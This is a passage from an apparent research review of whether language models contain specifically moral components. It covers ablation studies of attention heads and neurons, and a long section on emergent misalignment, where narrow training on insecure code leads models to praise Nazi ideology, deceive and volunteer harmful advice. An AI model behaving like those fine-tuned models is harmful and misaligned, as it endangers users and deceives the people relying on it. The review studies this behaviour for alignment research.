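In Shi's data, Qwen's activations contain information that the model seems not to use when it answers. The answer probe identified the correct answer to all 240 test questions, while Qwen's own answers were correct only 61% of the time. The probe may have relied on quirks in how the benchmarks were written rather than anything about right and wrong.

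Steering can't close this gap, because adding a direction may change a model's answer even if the model does not normally rely on that direction. In Shi's experiments, random directions changed the log-odds by about 0.7 on average, about 40% of the 1.7 change from the framing direction at the same strength. Reblitz-Richardson also reports steering and removal effects for the six foundations, but describes them as preliminary because there was no comparison with random directions.

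Liga and colleagues provide better evidence of how much a model uses its moral categories. They showed 14 models short phrases about conduct, each followed by "is a matter of". The models completed the phrase with the same standard (moral, prudential, etiquette, aesthetic or epistemic) that human annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time. The team then removed the direction associated with moral words from one layer of each of the eight smallest models. In seven of them, the preference for the better of two moral acts weakened by 2 to 11%, and preferences in non-moral cases weakened less or not at all.

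So these models use the category a little when they reach a verdict. The true effect could be larger, since removing a direction from one layer may leave the same information elsewhere. In sharp contrast, the team also found that a single direction for good and bad moved verdicts about morality, prudence, manners, taste and the quality of objects in all 14 models. This suggests that a small model can recognize theft as a moral matter but still judge it in much the same way as a rude remark or an ugly mural.

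### Moral categories or ways of writing

Even a moral category that a model uses may come from patterns in human writing. Stories about loyalty tend to involve teams, armies and families, while stories about sanctity tend to involve bodies, food and religion. A model that learned to predict such text would need to distinguish these subjects whether or not it had separate moral concerns.

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support theories on which human morality has several foundations over theories that reduce it to perceived harm. The inference is weak, because someone who thinks all immorality comes down to harm can accept that people describe the harm of treason and the harm of incest in different words, and that a model trained on those words will represent the two harms differently.

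Researchers can control for subject matter by comparing phrases that differ as little as possible. Liga and colleagues did this for the difference between moral and prudential matters, with pairs such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on other phrases identified the moral phrase in 90% of these pairs. This suggests that the models represent more than the topic, at least for this distinction.

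Researchers could do the same for the foundations. For example, a nurse who tells a rival hospital about her ward's plans is disloyal, while a nurse who ignores the head of her ward defies authority. If directions learned from examples about soldiers and schoolchildren could sort several hundred pairs like this one, with the setting and most of the words held fixed, it would be much harder to attribute those directions to subject matter. Loyalty and authority would be a demanding first test because they are the two foundations that the 14 models barely separate.

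### Moral foundations in the brain

Brain imaging shows broadly similar results in people. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people as they judged short vignettes. Moral violations reliably activated regions that people use to think about other minds, compared with breaches of convention. Within this shared activity, each foundation had a distinguishable pattern spread across the cortex. Hopp said in a UC Santa Barbara article that an algorithm could reliably identify from brain activity which foundation someone was judging, and that viewing morality as one thing can be compatible with viewing it as many.

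Chen et al. (2025) found the same combination in people who watched a feature film in the scanner. They used different categories (virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion), which had clearly different neural patterns but a common basis, particularly in the temporoparietal junction.

Reblitz-Richardson likewise found distinct patterns with a common part in OLMo-2. The resemblance is real but not very informative, because an algorithm that identifies a moral foundation from a brain scan is a kind of probe and has the same limits. It can't show that the brain needs the pattern to reach a verdict. It might also succeed partly because stories about treason and incest make people picture different things, which is the same problem with subject matter that probes of models have.

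## Removing internal parts to test for moral machinery

Neurologists test whether a judgment depends on a part of the brain by studying people who have lost that part. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model through ablation, which means deliberately switching off some of its attention heads or neurons (the individual units inside a layer).

### What a lesion in a model can show

Removing parts of a language model is in some ways a better experiment than studying people with brain damage. Koenigs and colleagues had six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and had to compare them with other people. Researchers can test the same language model before and after removing parts, restore those parts, and repeat the experiment with a random set of parts of the same size.

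In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used ablation on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, testing them on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most and replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a similar problem with a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The difference was smaller for social reasoning (7.9% and 2.0%), but it appeared in all four domains.

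Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced activations with averages or zeros instead of borrowing them from a problem with a different answer. This matters because borrowed activations could push a model towards mistakes, which is worse than losing a part. The study did not cover morality, but it shows that ablation can separate abilities in a language model when they depend on different parts.

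### Where the comparison breaks down

Failing to find a separation is harder to interpret, because removing a few units may do little even if the model normally uses them. Neural networks often spread information over many units, so their performance tends to decline gradually as damage increases. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this gradual decline as a similarity to brains.

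When one part of a model is removed, other parts can also seem to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads, although the repair was incomplete and varied a lot.

This may not be repair at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Many later parts of the model pushed the other way, in proportion to the core's signal. The contribution of a later part r to the verdict was roughly

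E_r = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core's signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight.

Suppose the core adds 6 units of support for the correct verdict, and a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2. The intact model has 6 − 2 = 4 units of support. Removing the core's signal brings both contributions to zero, so support falls by 4, and the ablation understates the core's own contribution by a third. The counterweight has only stopped subtracting support, but it looks as if it repaired some of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 counterweights among 81 later parts, but they had chosen parts associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion could differ among other parts. We also don't know whether moral verdicts have such counterweights.

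Ablation can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common and can be harmless, but can also activate pathways the model does not normally use. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the results of a lesion as "a controlled stress test" rather than a description of what the missing part normally does.

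Liga and colleagues saw an extreme case in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B. When they replaced the output of each of ten suspected moral heads with its average, the models lost all their preferences, including those unrelated to morality. Some random sets of ten heads had the same effect. Without the random sets and the non-moral tests, the researchers could have mistaken the ten heads for a moral centre.

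### Moral neurons and neutral controls

Some earlier studies did claim to find moral parts. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, used 240 pairs of statements covering six moral foundations, each pairing a statement that expressed a moral view with one that rejected it. They looked for neurons that were consistently more active for one kind of statement, ablated them, and concluded that the results supported "discrete sub-circuits" for morality. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) similarly found "value neurons" by comparing opposite sides of a value.

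Schacht and Lanquillon describe their method in a blog post, *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*. A neuron typically had to activate more strongly for one kind of statement in 55 to 60% of pairs, and the difference in activation had to exceed a small threshold. The percentage requirement is weak, because with 40 pairs, the average per foundation, a neuron that responded at random would reach at least 55% for the moral statement about 32% of the time.

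The statements are a bigger problem. In both pairs the post prints, the moral statement asserts an obligation, such as helping a stranger in distress, and the immoral one denies it. A neuron that distinguished "you should" from "you needn't" would pass this test even if it responded just as strongly to advice about wearing a helmet. The neutral statements can't rule this out, because they assert no obligation of any kind.

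Schacht and Lanquillon scored the ablations with a probe they had trained to tell moral text from neutral text. Ablating "care" neurons made some models' answers less empathetic, but a colder answer can still contain the same judgment. Some ablations also affected grammar. The study gives reasonable evidence that these neurons influence how a model writes about moral topics, but much weaker evidence that they are specific to morality.

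Liga and colleagues had the same problem in their first search. In Llama 3.2 1B, 98% of the attention heads had a larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When they instead compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same prompt and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03, so almost every head had looked moral because the first comparison used neutral pairs.

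### Pairs that separate morality from other judgments

Liga and colleagues then designed a larger study around this comparison. If a head affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", it could be responding to moral content, to the need for a judgment of any kind, or to the word "morally". Prompts that vary only one of these can be used to distinguish between these explanations.

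The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In a moral pair, one version is morally better. In a pair about another norm, one version is better by standards of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. In a descriptive pair, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, one version is better but nobody's conduct is being judged.

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and whether the difference was moral, a matter of another norm, or neither. This left 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms and 40 descriptive pairs. The annotators' average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

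The team showed the pairs to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase came after the same two sentences, in which a sunny day is good and a flat tyre is bad. The phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is". Its score was the probability that the next word would be one of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability that it would be one of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

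### One pair through the procedure

Take the phrases "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The model processes both. The researchers then rerun the mocking version, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the comforting version. The change in the score is the effect of that head. They do this for every head, one at a time, and calculate each head's share:

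share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

The numbers below are invented. They are for two heads, A and B, on the playground pair and on an etiquette pair about greeting or avoiding a party's host.

| | Comforting or mocking the child | Greeting or avoiding the host |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the better version | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score of the worse version | −0.30 | −0.05 |
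| Model's preference | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Effect of head A | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Effect of head B | −0.03 | −0.015 |
| Sum of absolute effects, all heads | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Combined share of A and B | 20% | 20% |

Heads A and B both have twice as large an effect on the moral pair, but so does the average head, because the model has a stronger preference about the child than about the host. A researcher who compared raw effects would call A and B moral, but their combined share is the same for both pairs, so the moral-to-other ratio is 1.

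For each model, Liga and colleagues tested the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in their first search. They used only new pairs because heads tend to look more specific on the pairs used to select them.

### Heads for good and bad

Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore mattered about as much for etiquette or evidence as for morality. Without the word, they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so their effect did not depend on the word alone.

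To check whether the first search had picked the wrong heads, Liga and colleagues chose new heads using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratios were 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it. They also searched for heads whose share was larger for moral pairs than for other norms. These heads kept some of their advantage on new pairs, but so did heads chosen because they favoured the other norms. These results are fairly strong evidence against a small set of specifically moral heads in these models.

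Copying a head's output shows that it can change a verdict. To test whether a model needs the heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages. With "morally" in the prompt, the preference for the better version shrank by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for other norms, compared with about 1% when they did this to random heads.

They also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable (such as training an enormous dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (such as smothering a crying baby). Removing the heads reduced the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

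Removing the heads mostly weakened the models' verdicts. Despite the 39% loss, the models could still tell acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. In the prompt with "morally", the chance that a random acceptable scenario would outscore a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. The ETHICS result also can't show that the heads are specific to morality, because all its scenarios involve morality.

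The heads seem to help with telling good from bad in general, or perhaps with choosing words that express it, so even "heads for judging conduct" is too narrow a description. The team wrote extra pairs about things that simply happen to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share for these pairs as for pairs about prudence or manners. When the models had to pick between options labelled A and B for moral pairs, with no evaluative words, the ten heads mattered more than any of the 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models.

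### The word "morally" and the moral category

Many supposed moral features turned out to respond to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders to find features that separated moral from neutral prompts. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and most of the neutral ones in "typically", so the search largely found features that detected the ending. These features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" as on moral phrases. On moral phrases without the word, their activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its usual level.

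Removing the direction for the moral category slightly weakened moral verdicts (by 2 to 11% in seven of eight models), so something more specific does exist. Information about the category is also widespread. A classifier could identify which of the five standards applied with 83% accuracy, whether it used the output of ten random heads or of the ten the team had selected.

In each of four Llama models, Liga and colleagues also found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and barely affected other verdicts. These look like better candidates for moral neurons, but in a stricter test on matched pairs like the one about a child's seatbelt and one's own, removing them from Llama 3.2 1B weakened the prudential verdicts almost as much as the moral ones (5.4% versus 5.9%). The neurons apparently respond to the kind of situation that moral pairs describe, whether or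 not anyone else is at risk.

Liga and colleagues tested only small open models. Han and colleagues found that the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks. The models in Liga and colleagues' study could do their task, so the cases differ, but more capable models might still have more specialised parts. Liga and colleagues also gave every model, including those trained for conversation, short phrases as raw text and measured only the next word.

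### A test for the other components

The study compares moral verdicts with other verdicts. It doesn't test sensitivity, because a phrase about mocking a child contains little besides the act to be judged. It doesn't test motivation or action either, because the model doesn't have to give anything up or do anything.

An ablation experiment could use the audit that mentions the workers' passports to test all four of Rest's components. Each task would need a non-moral counterpart, which could be based on the expiring patent licence. Each task would also have to supply the results of the earlier steps. Otherwise a model that missed the passports would also fail every later task, and damage to noticing alone would look like damage to all four components.

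| Task | What the model is given | Moral version | Non-moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The audit, with no hint | Does it mention the confiscated passports? | Does it mention the expiring licence? |
| Judging | The relevant fact and a question | Is keeping the passports acceptable? | Is letting the licence lapse sensible? |
| Motivation | The fact, the verdict and an order to sign today | Does it hold up the contract over the passports? | Does it hold up the contract over the licence? |
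| Action | A decision to act, and a form that keeps failing | Does it get the abuse reported? | Does it get the licence renewed? |

The motivation and action tasks should take place in a simulated workplace where the model can act using tools. This requires a large open model. Many of these are mixtures of experts, in which each word passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged both these kinds of blocks and groups of neurons.

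Researchers would first use half of the items to find the parts of the model that matter most for each task. Neuroscientists do something similar to find brain regions involved in understanding other minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes how they compare stories about a person's false belief with stories about a picture that contains false information. In the test on language models, the control would be the case in which the agency keeps only photocopies of the passports.

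They would then remove each set of parts and run all the tasks on the other half of the items. As controls, they would remove random sets of parts from the same layers and test grammar and coherence. The table shows an invented result for noticing and judging, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Parts removed | Moral noticing | Moral judging | Non-moral noticing | Non-moral judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
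| Those found with moral noticing | 30 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Those found with moral judging | 4 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Random parts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This would be a double dissociation between two specifically moral components. If removing the noticing parts also cut non-moral noticing by 30 points, and removing the judging parts also cut non-moral judging by 25, Rest's division would still hold, but neither component would be specific to morality. If removing either set of parts damaged both moral tasks and spared the non-moral ones, the model would have a single moral capacity. Liga and colleagues' results make a specifically moral judging component unlikely, at least in small models, but nobody has the relevant data for noticing.

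Real effects would probably be smaller. They might be like those for social reasoning in the study by Han and colleagues, where the two falls in accuracy differed by about 6 points. An experiment with 200 test items per task and accuracy around 80% could easily miss a difference of that size, because the standard error of the difference would also be almost 6 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. Testing the same items before and after the damage should reduce it further.

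Even if the test showed no separation between moral noticing and moral judging, redundant parts could be masking one. Researchers should repeat the test while removing more and more parts, from perhaps 0.1% of neurons to 5%, and also try weakening the parts instead of removing them. If moral noticing and moral judging declined together at every level while grammar and the non-moral tasks held up, that would be much stronger evidence for a single moral capacity than any correlation between test scores.

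## Narrow harmful training and the case for a single moral factor

Besides removing parts of a model, researchers can corrupt one of its values through training and see whether the others change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They first reported this result in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. If GPT-4o had kept its standards for safe code separate from its honesty and its concern for people, the training should have left the other two unchanged.

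The spread of harm after narrow training looks like evidence for a single moral factor, one internal variable behind all moral conduct, but it could happen without one. A brain injury destroys tissue, whereas training adjusts the whole model in whatever way makes the example answers more likely. If the easiest way to do this is one change that affects many behaviours, those behaviours will shift together even if separate parts produce them.

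### What the original experiments found

The training set had 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. After training on this set, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. The 20% is probably higher than the typical rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the original team picked those eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%.

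The controls are more informative than the rate. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

Another control used models trained to comply with harmful requests. They complied but did not volunteer harm in ordinary conversation. The insecure-code models typically refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. This is close to a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and avoiding unprompted harm. Neither is one of Rest's components, but the pattern still counts against a single factor behind all moral conduct.

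The training examples don't have to describe anything harmful. Betley and colleagues also trained models on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

### How far it holds in newer models

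Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in four large models. On a 100-point alignment scale, training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's score from 93 to 42 and Qwen3.5's from 89 to 54. Training on secure code left GPT-4.1 at 94 and lowered Qwen3.5 only to 84.

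Open models vary much more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models with 13 training sets and saw no clear relation to size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not check what happens above 200 billion.

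The two newest models in that study changed least. Gemma 4 31B shifted by 0.08 on average and Qwen3.8 27B by 0.001, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.57. The training method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its small shift. Two models are not enough to show that newer ones resist the effect, especially since Qwen3.5 did not.

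Models also learned to write flawed code before they became generally harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before any broad misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues saw the same order in a 32-billion-parameter model. There, the skill kept improving after the wider harm appeared, and they doubted that stopping training early would prevent the problem.

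### Whether all harmful behaviours move together

A single factor makes a prediction about amounts. If F_i is how far training moved the factor in model i, and λ_b is how strongly behaviour b depends on it, the change in that behaviour is

Δ_ib = λ_b F_i

The ratio between the changes in any two behaviours should then be the same in every model, because F_i cancels out. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

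Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The table gives their averages over the 13 training sets for three behaviours in four of the models.

| Model | Hallucination | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

In Ministral, deception rose about as much as dangerous content, but in Gemma 4 it rose 13 times as much. Across all eight models, changes in dangerous content correlate at 0.95 with changes in hallucination but at only 0.54 with changes in deception. One factor with fixed λs can't produce this pattern. The ratios are rough, because the models already behaved deceptively in 46 to 70% of cases before training, which leaves little room for increases and makes small changes look large.

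The eight behaviours still tend to change together. The misalignment rate on the original eight questions has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change across the behaviours. But the rate leaves 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained, and pairs of models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. In many of those pairs, both models probably scored zero on the eight questions, so the gap partly reflects how little such a short test detects. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be chance.

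### Evidence for a shared cause

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained separately on different harmful datasets ended up with nearly the same direction for misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of the cosine similarities were above 0.8. The direction from one model could also be used to suppress misalignment in others.

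The same year, researchers at OpenAI found a single feature inside a model that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it made misalignment more or less common. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to being an assistant. Steering a single feature caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring a misaligned model back almost to normal. When the team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

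*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that harmful training uses a set of directions the model already has. Blocking those directions completely during training kept the misalignment from returning in a second pass through the data. Earlier attempts that only discouraged a direction or feature failed, in one case because the model came to represent the same trait along other directions, so the trait can exist without a direction that controls misalignment.

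In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues proposed that narrow harmful training changes the model's character, a stable disposition that shapes its answers on every topic. They compared training on incorrect advice with training on an openly malicious assistant's answers to the same questions. In two models, the malicious answers produced far more misalignment and hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test, while the incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment and lowered those scores.

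This shows that a character can spread from one topic to others. It does less to explain the insecure-code result, where the training answers contained no open malice. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also depends on a strict definition of misalignment, which excluded answers that were only wrong or rude. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from inside the models as correlational.

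In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for parts that misaligned models share. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model towards the copy's misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. The table shows the effect of replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

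| Training topic | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one copy to another also restored 59 to 119% of their effect on the copy's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the copies misbehave partly through the same heads. But the copies all came from the same original model, and a few of its heads may be influential whatever the training. The results also rest on nine questions, and more than half of the medical copy's misalignment remained after the replacement.

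### Evidence that the harm depends on the training data

Li and colleagues explain the spread of harm as ordinary generalisation, with the strongest effects on questions that resemble the training examples. They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and measured how far each one was from the average training question, using the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

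Questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set. The same comparison in untrained models gave −0.07, so the pattern comes from the training and not from the questions alone.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts any one answer. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and used the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. Open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly linked to distance.

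Format also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average and changed the direction that the researchers found inside the model.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
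| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

When Li and colleagues removed the medical model's own direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code version of the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. Removing a direction can therefore reduce misalignment after one kind of training and increase it after another.

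They also compared harmful training with telling the original model to be evil. Harm fell with distance in all four models trained on insecure code, with an average correlation of −0.75. For the evil instruction, the average was −0.08, but the correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after training, to 0.69 in Gemma.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sets of evidence conflict over whether there is a single direction for misalignment in general. Li and colleagues' results suggest not, since directions agree closely between training sets with a similar conversational format but not between advice and code. Haseeb and Tahir used only advice, so their shared heads may not matter in a model trained on insecure code. Repeating their experiment with a code-trained copy would be a simple check.

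Otherwise, the studies mostly measure different things. Distance helps predict which questions will get a harmful answer, while features and heads help explain how the model produces one. Distance also can't explain why the answers are harmful at all. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment even though the distances were the same.

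The comparison with an evil instruction is weaker evidence against a change of character than Li and colleagues suggest. An instruction applies to the whole conversation, but a character learned from medical questions might appear most strongly when someone asks for advice. The model's answers would then become less harmful as questions became less like those in training, even if it had learned to play a villain.

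### Four readings and what each predicts

The results leave at least four explanations open, and they differ most clearly over whether moral knowledge survives when conduct changes.

| Reading | What training changes | Harm far from the training data | Moral judgments | Other judgments of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral factor | A variable behind all moral judgment and conduct | Common, and of every kind | Worse on every topic | Unchanged |
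| One adopted character | The character the model plays | Common where it suits the character | Intact, though the character may lie | Intact, though the character may lie |
| General evaluation | Whether the model favours better or worse options | Common | Reversed | Reversed |
| Similarity to training examples | Answers to similar questions | Rare | Changed only near the training data | Changed only near the training data |

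The case of the workers' passports could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would ask a model trained on bad medical advice how an agency should stop its workers from leaving, whether it may keep their passports, and what a labour inspector would say. They would also ask whether a rusty frying pan is a good buy. A model acting as a villain might recommend keeping the passports and defend doing so, but could still predict that the inspector would object. A model with a damaged moral factor would fail to predict the inspector's objection but would still advise against buying the pan. A model that had come to favour worse options of every kind would recommend the pan too. To test whether the answers depend on similarity to the training examples, the researchers would repeat the questions in a different format.

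Existing results count most heavily against a specifically moral factor. Deception changes partly independently of other behavior, and a model can still refuse harmful requests after its ordinary conduct has deteriorated. Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for bad recorder playing, also produced misalignment and nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice. This is hard to explain with a moral factor, because such tastes harm nobody.

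General evaluation explains that result better, and it fits the heads that Liga and colleagues found to affect both moral and non-moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5 3B, so someone could check whether those heads are the ones Haseeb and Tahir found. But training on insecure code did no broad harm when the user had asked for insecure code, even though the code was just as bad. Costa and Vicente also found no detectable loss of general knowledge in the four insecure-code models, so these models had not learned to give the worse answer to everything. The harm also did not come from a fall in the general capability factor.

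The adopted-character reading best explains the control in which the flawed code was requested, because a teacher and a saboteur can write the same flawed program. But it probably needs more than one character, because OpenAI's researchers noticed that training on insecure code led to controlling and privacy-violating behaviour, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

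Training on insecure code may change more than the character a model plays by default. Costa and Vicente had four models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different people. After this training, GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across the four models, repeated answers as the same person became much less consistent. If the training had only replaced a helpful assistant with a villain, the model should still be able to play a nurse or a farmer as well as before. Part of this damage comes from training of any kind, since secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. The same changes appeared on a personality test, so they are not specific to morality.

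### Self-ratings for each moral foundation

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff partly tested whether values change together. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either incorrect trivia answers or insecure code. The models then completed a newer moral foundations questionnaire, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality, and rated themselves directly on each foundation.

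On average, the self-ratings shifted for five of the six foundations but not for authority. The original models had almost no preference about authority for training to weaken, so the lack of a shift doesn't show that this value survived independently of the others. The average also combines small shifts in opposite directions after the two kinds of training.

The largest model's scores after trivia training are more informative. A score of −0.5 represents the side of each foundation that the original models generally favoured, 0 is neutral and 0.5 represents the opposite side.

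| Foundation | Questionnaire, before | Questionnaire, after | Self-rating, before | Self-rating, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.20 |
| Equality | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.47 | 0.26 |
| Proportionality | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.21 |
| Loyalty | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.46 | 0.23 |
| Authority | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Purity | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.42 | 0.21 |

Every score changed sign. On the questionnaire, the scores before and after training correlate at −0.96, so the new profile nearly mirrors the old one. Random answers would have moved every score towards 0, and a consistently immoral model would not have moved towards the usual side on equality and purity. The simplest explanation is that the model learned from the trivia to give the opposite of its original answers, which it could do only if it still had access to them. The smaller versions did not do this.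 Their questionnaire scores ended up slightly on the opposite side of neutral, whatever they had been before.

The misaligned models' recovery also suggests that their moral knowledge survived. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the models on correct trivia answers. The largest model's self-rating on care returned to −0.43, and its score for harmful answers fell from 0.80 to 0.18, where 1 is the most harmful. Trivia answers don't teach a model to care about suffering, so the first round of training probably suppressed or reversed that concern without erasing it.

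The insecure-code models are harder to interpret. Their self-ratings moved close to neutral, while their questionnaire answers moved further towards the side the original models favoured. Random answers could explain the self-ratings, and a stronger tendency to agree with statements could explain the questionnaire scores.

Vaugrante and colleagues also found that models which rated themselves as more harmful really were more harmful (a correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions). This could mean that misaligned models retain knowledge of what harm is, much as people with psychopathy seem to keep most of their moral knowledge. But a model that has learned to give wrong answers would also call itself evil if the correct answer were "good". Asking it about other people's conduct, in a format unlike the trivia questions, would better test what knowledge it retains.

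## Moral components as functional roles or human kinds

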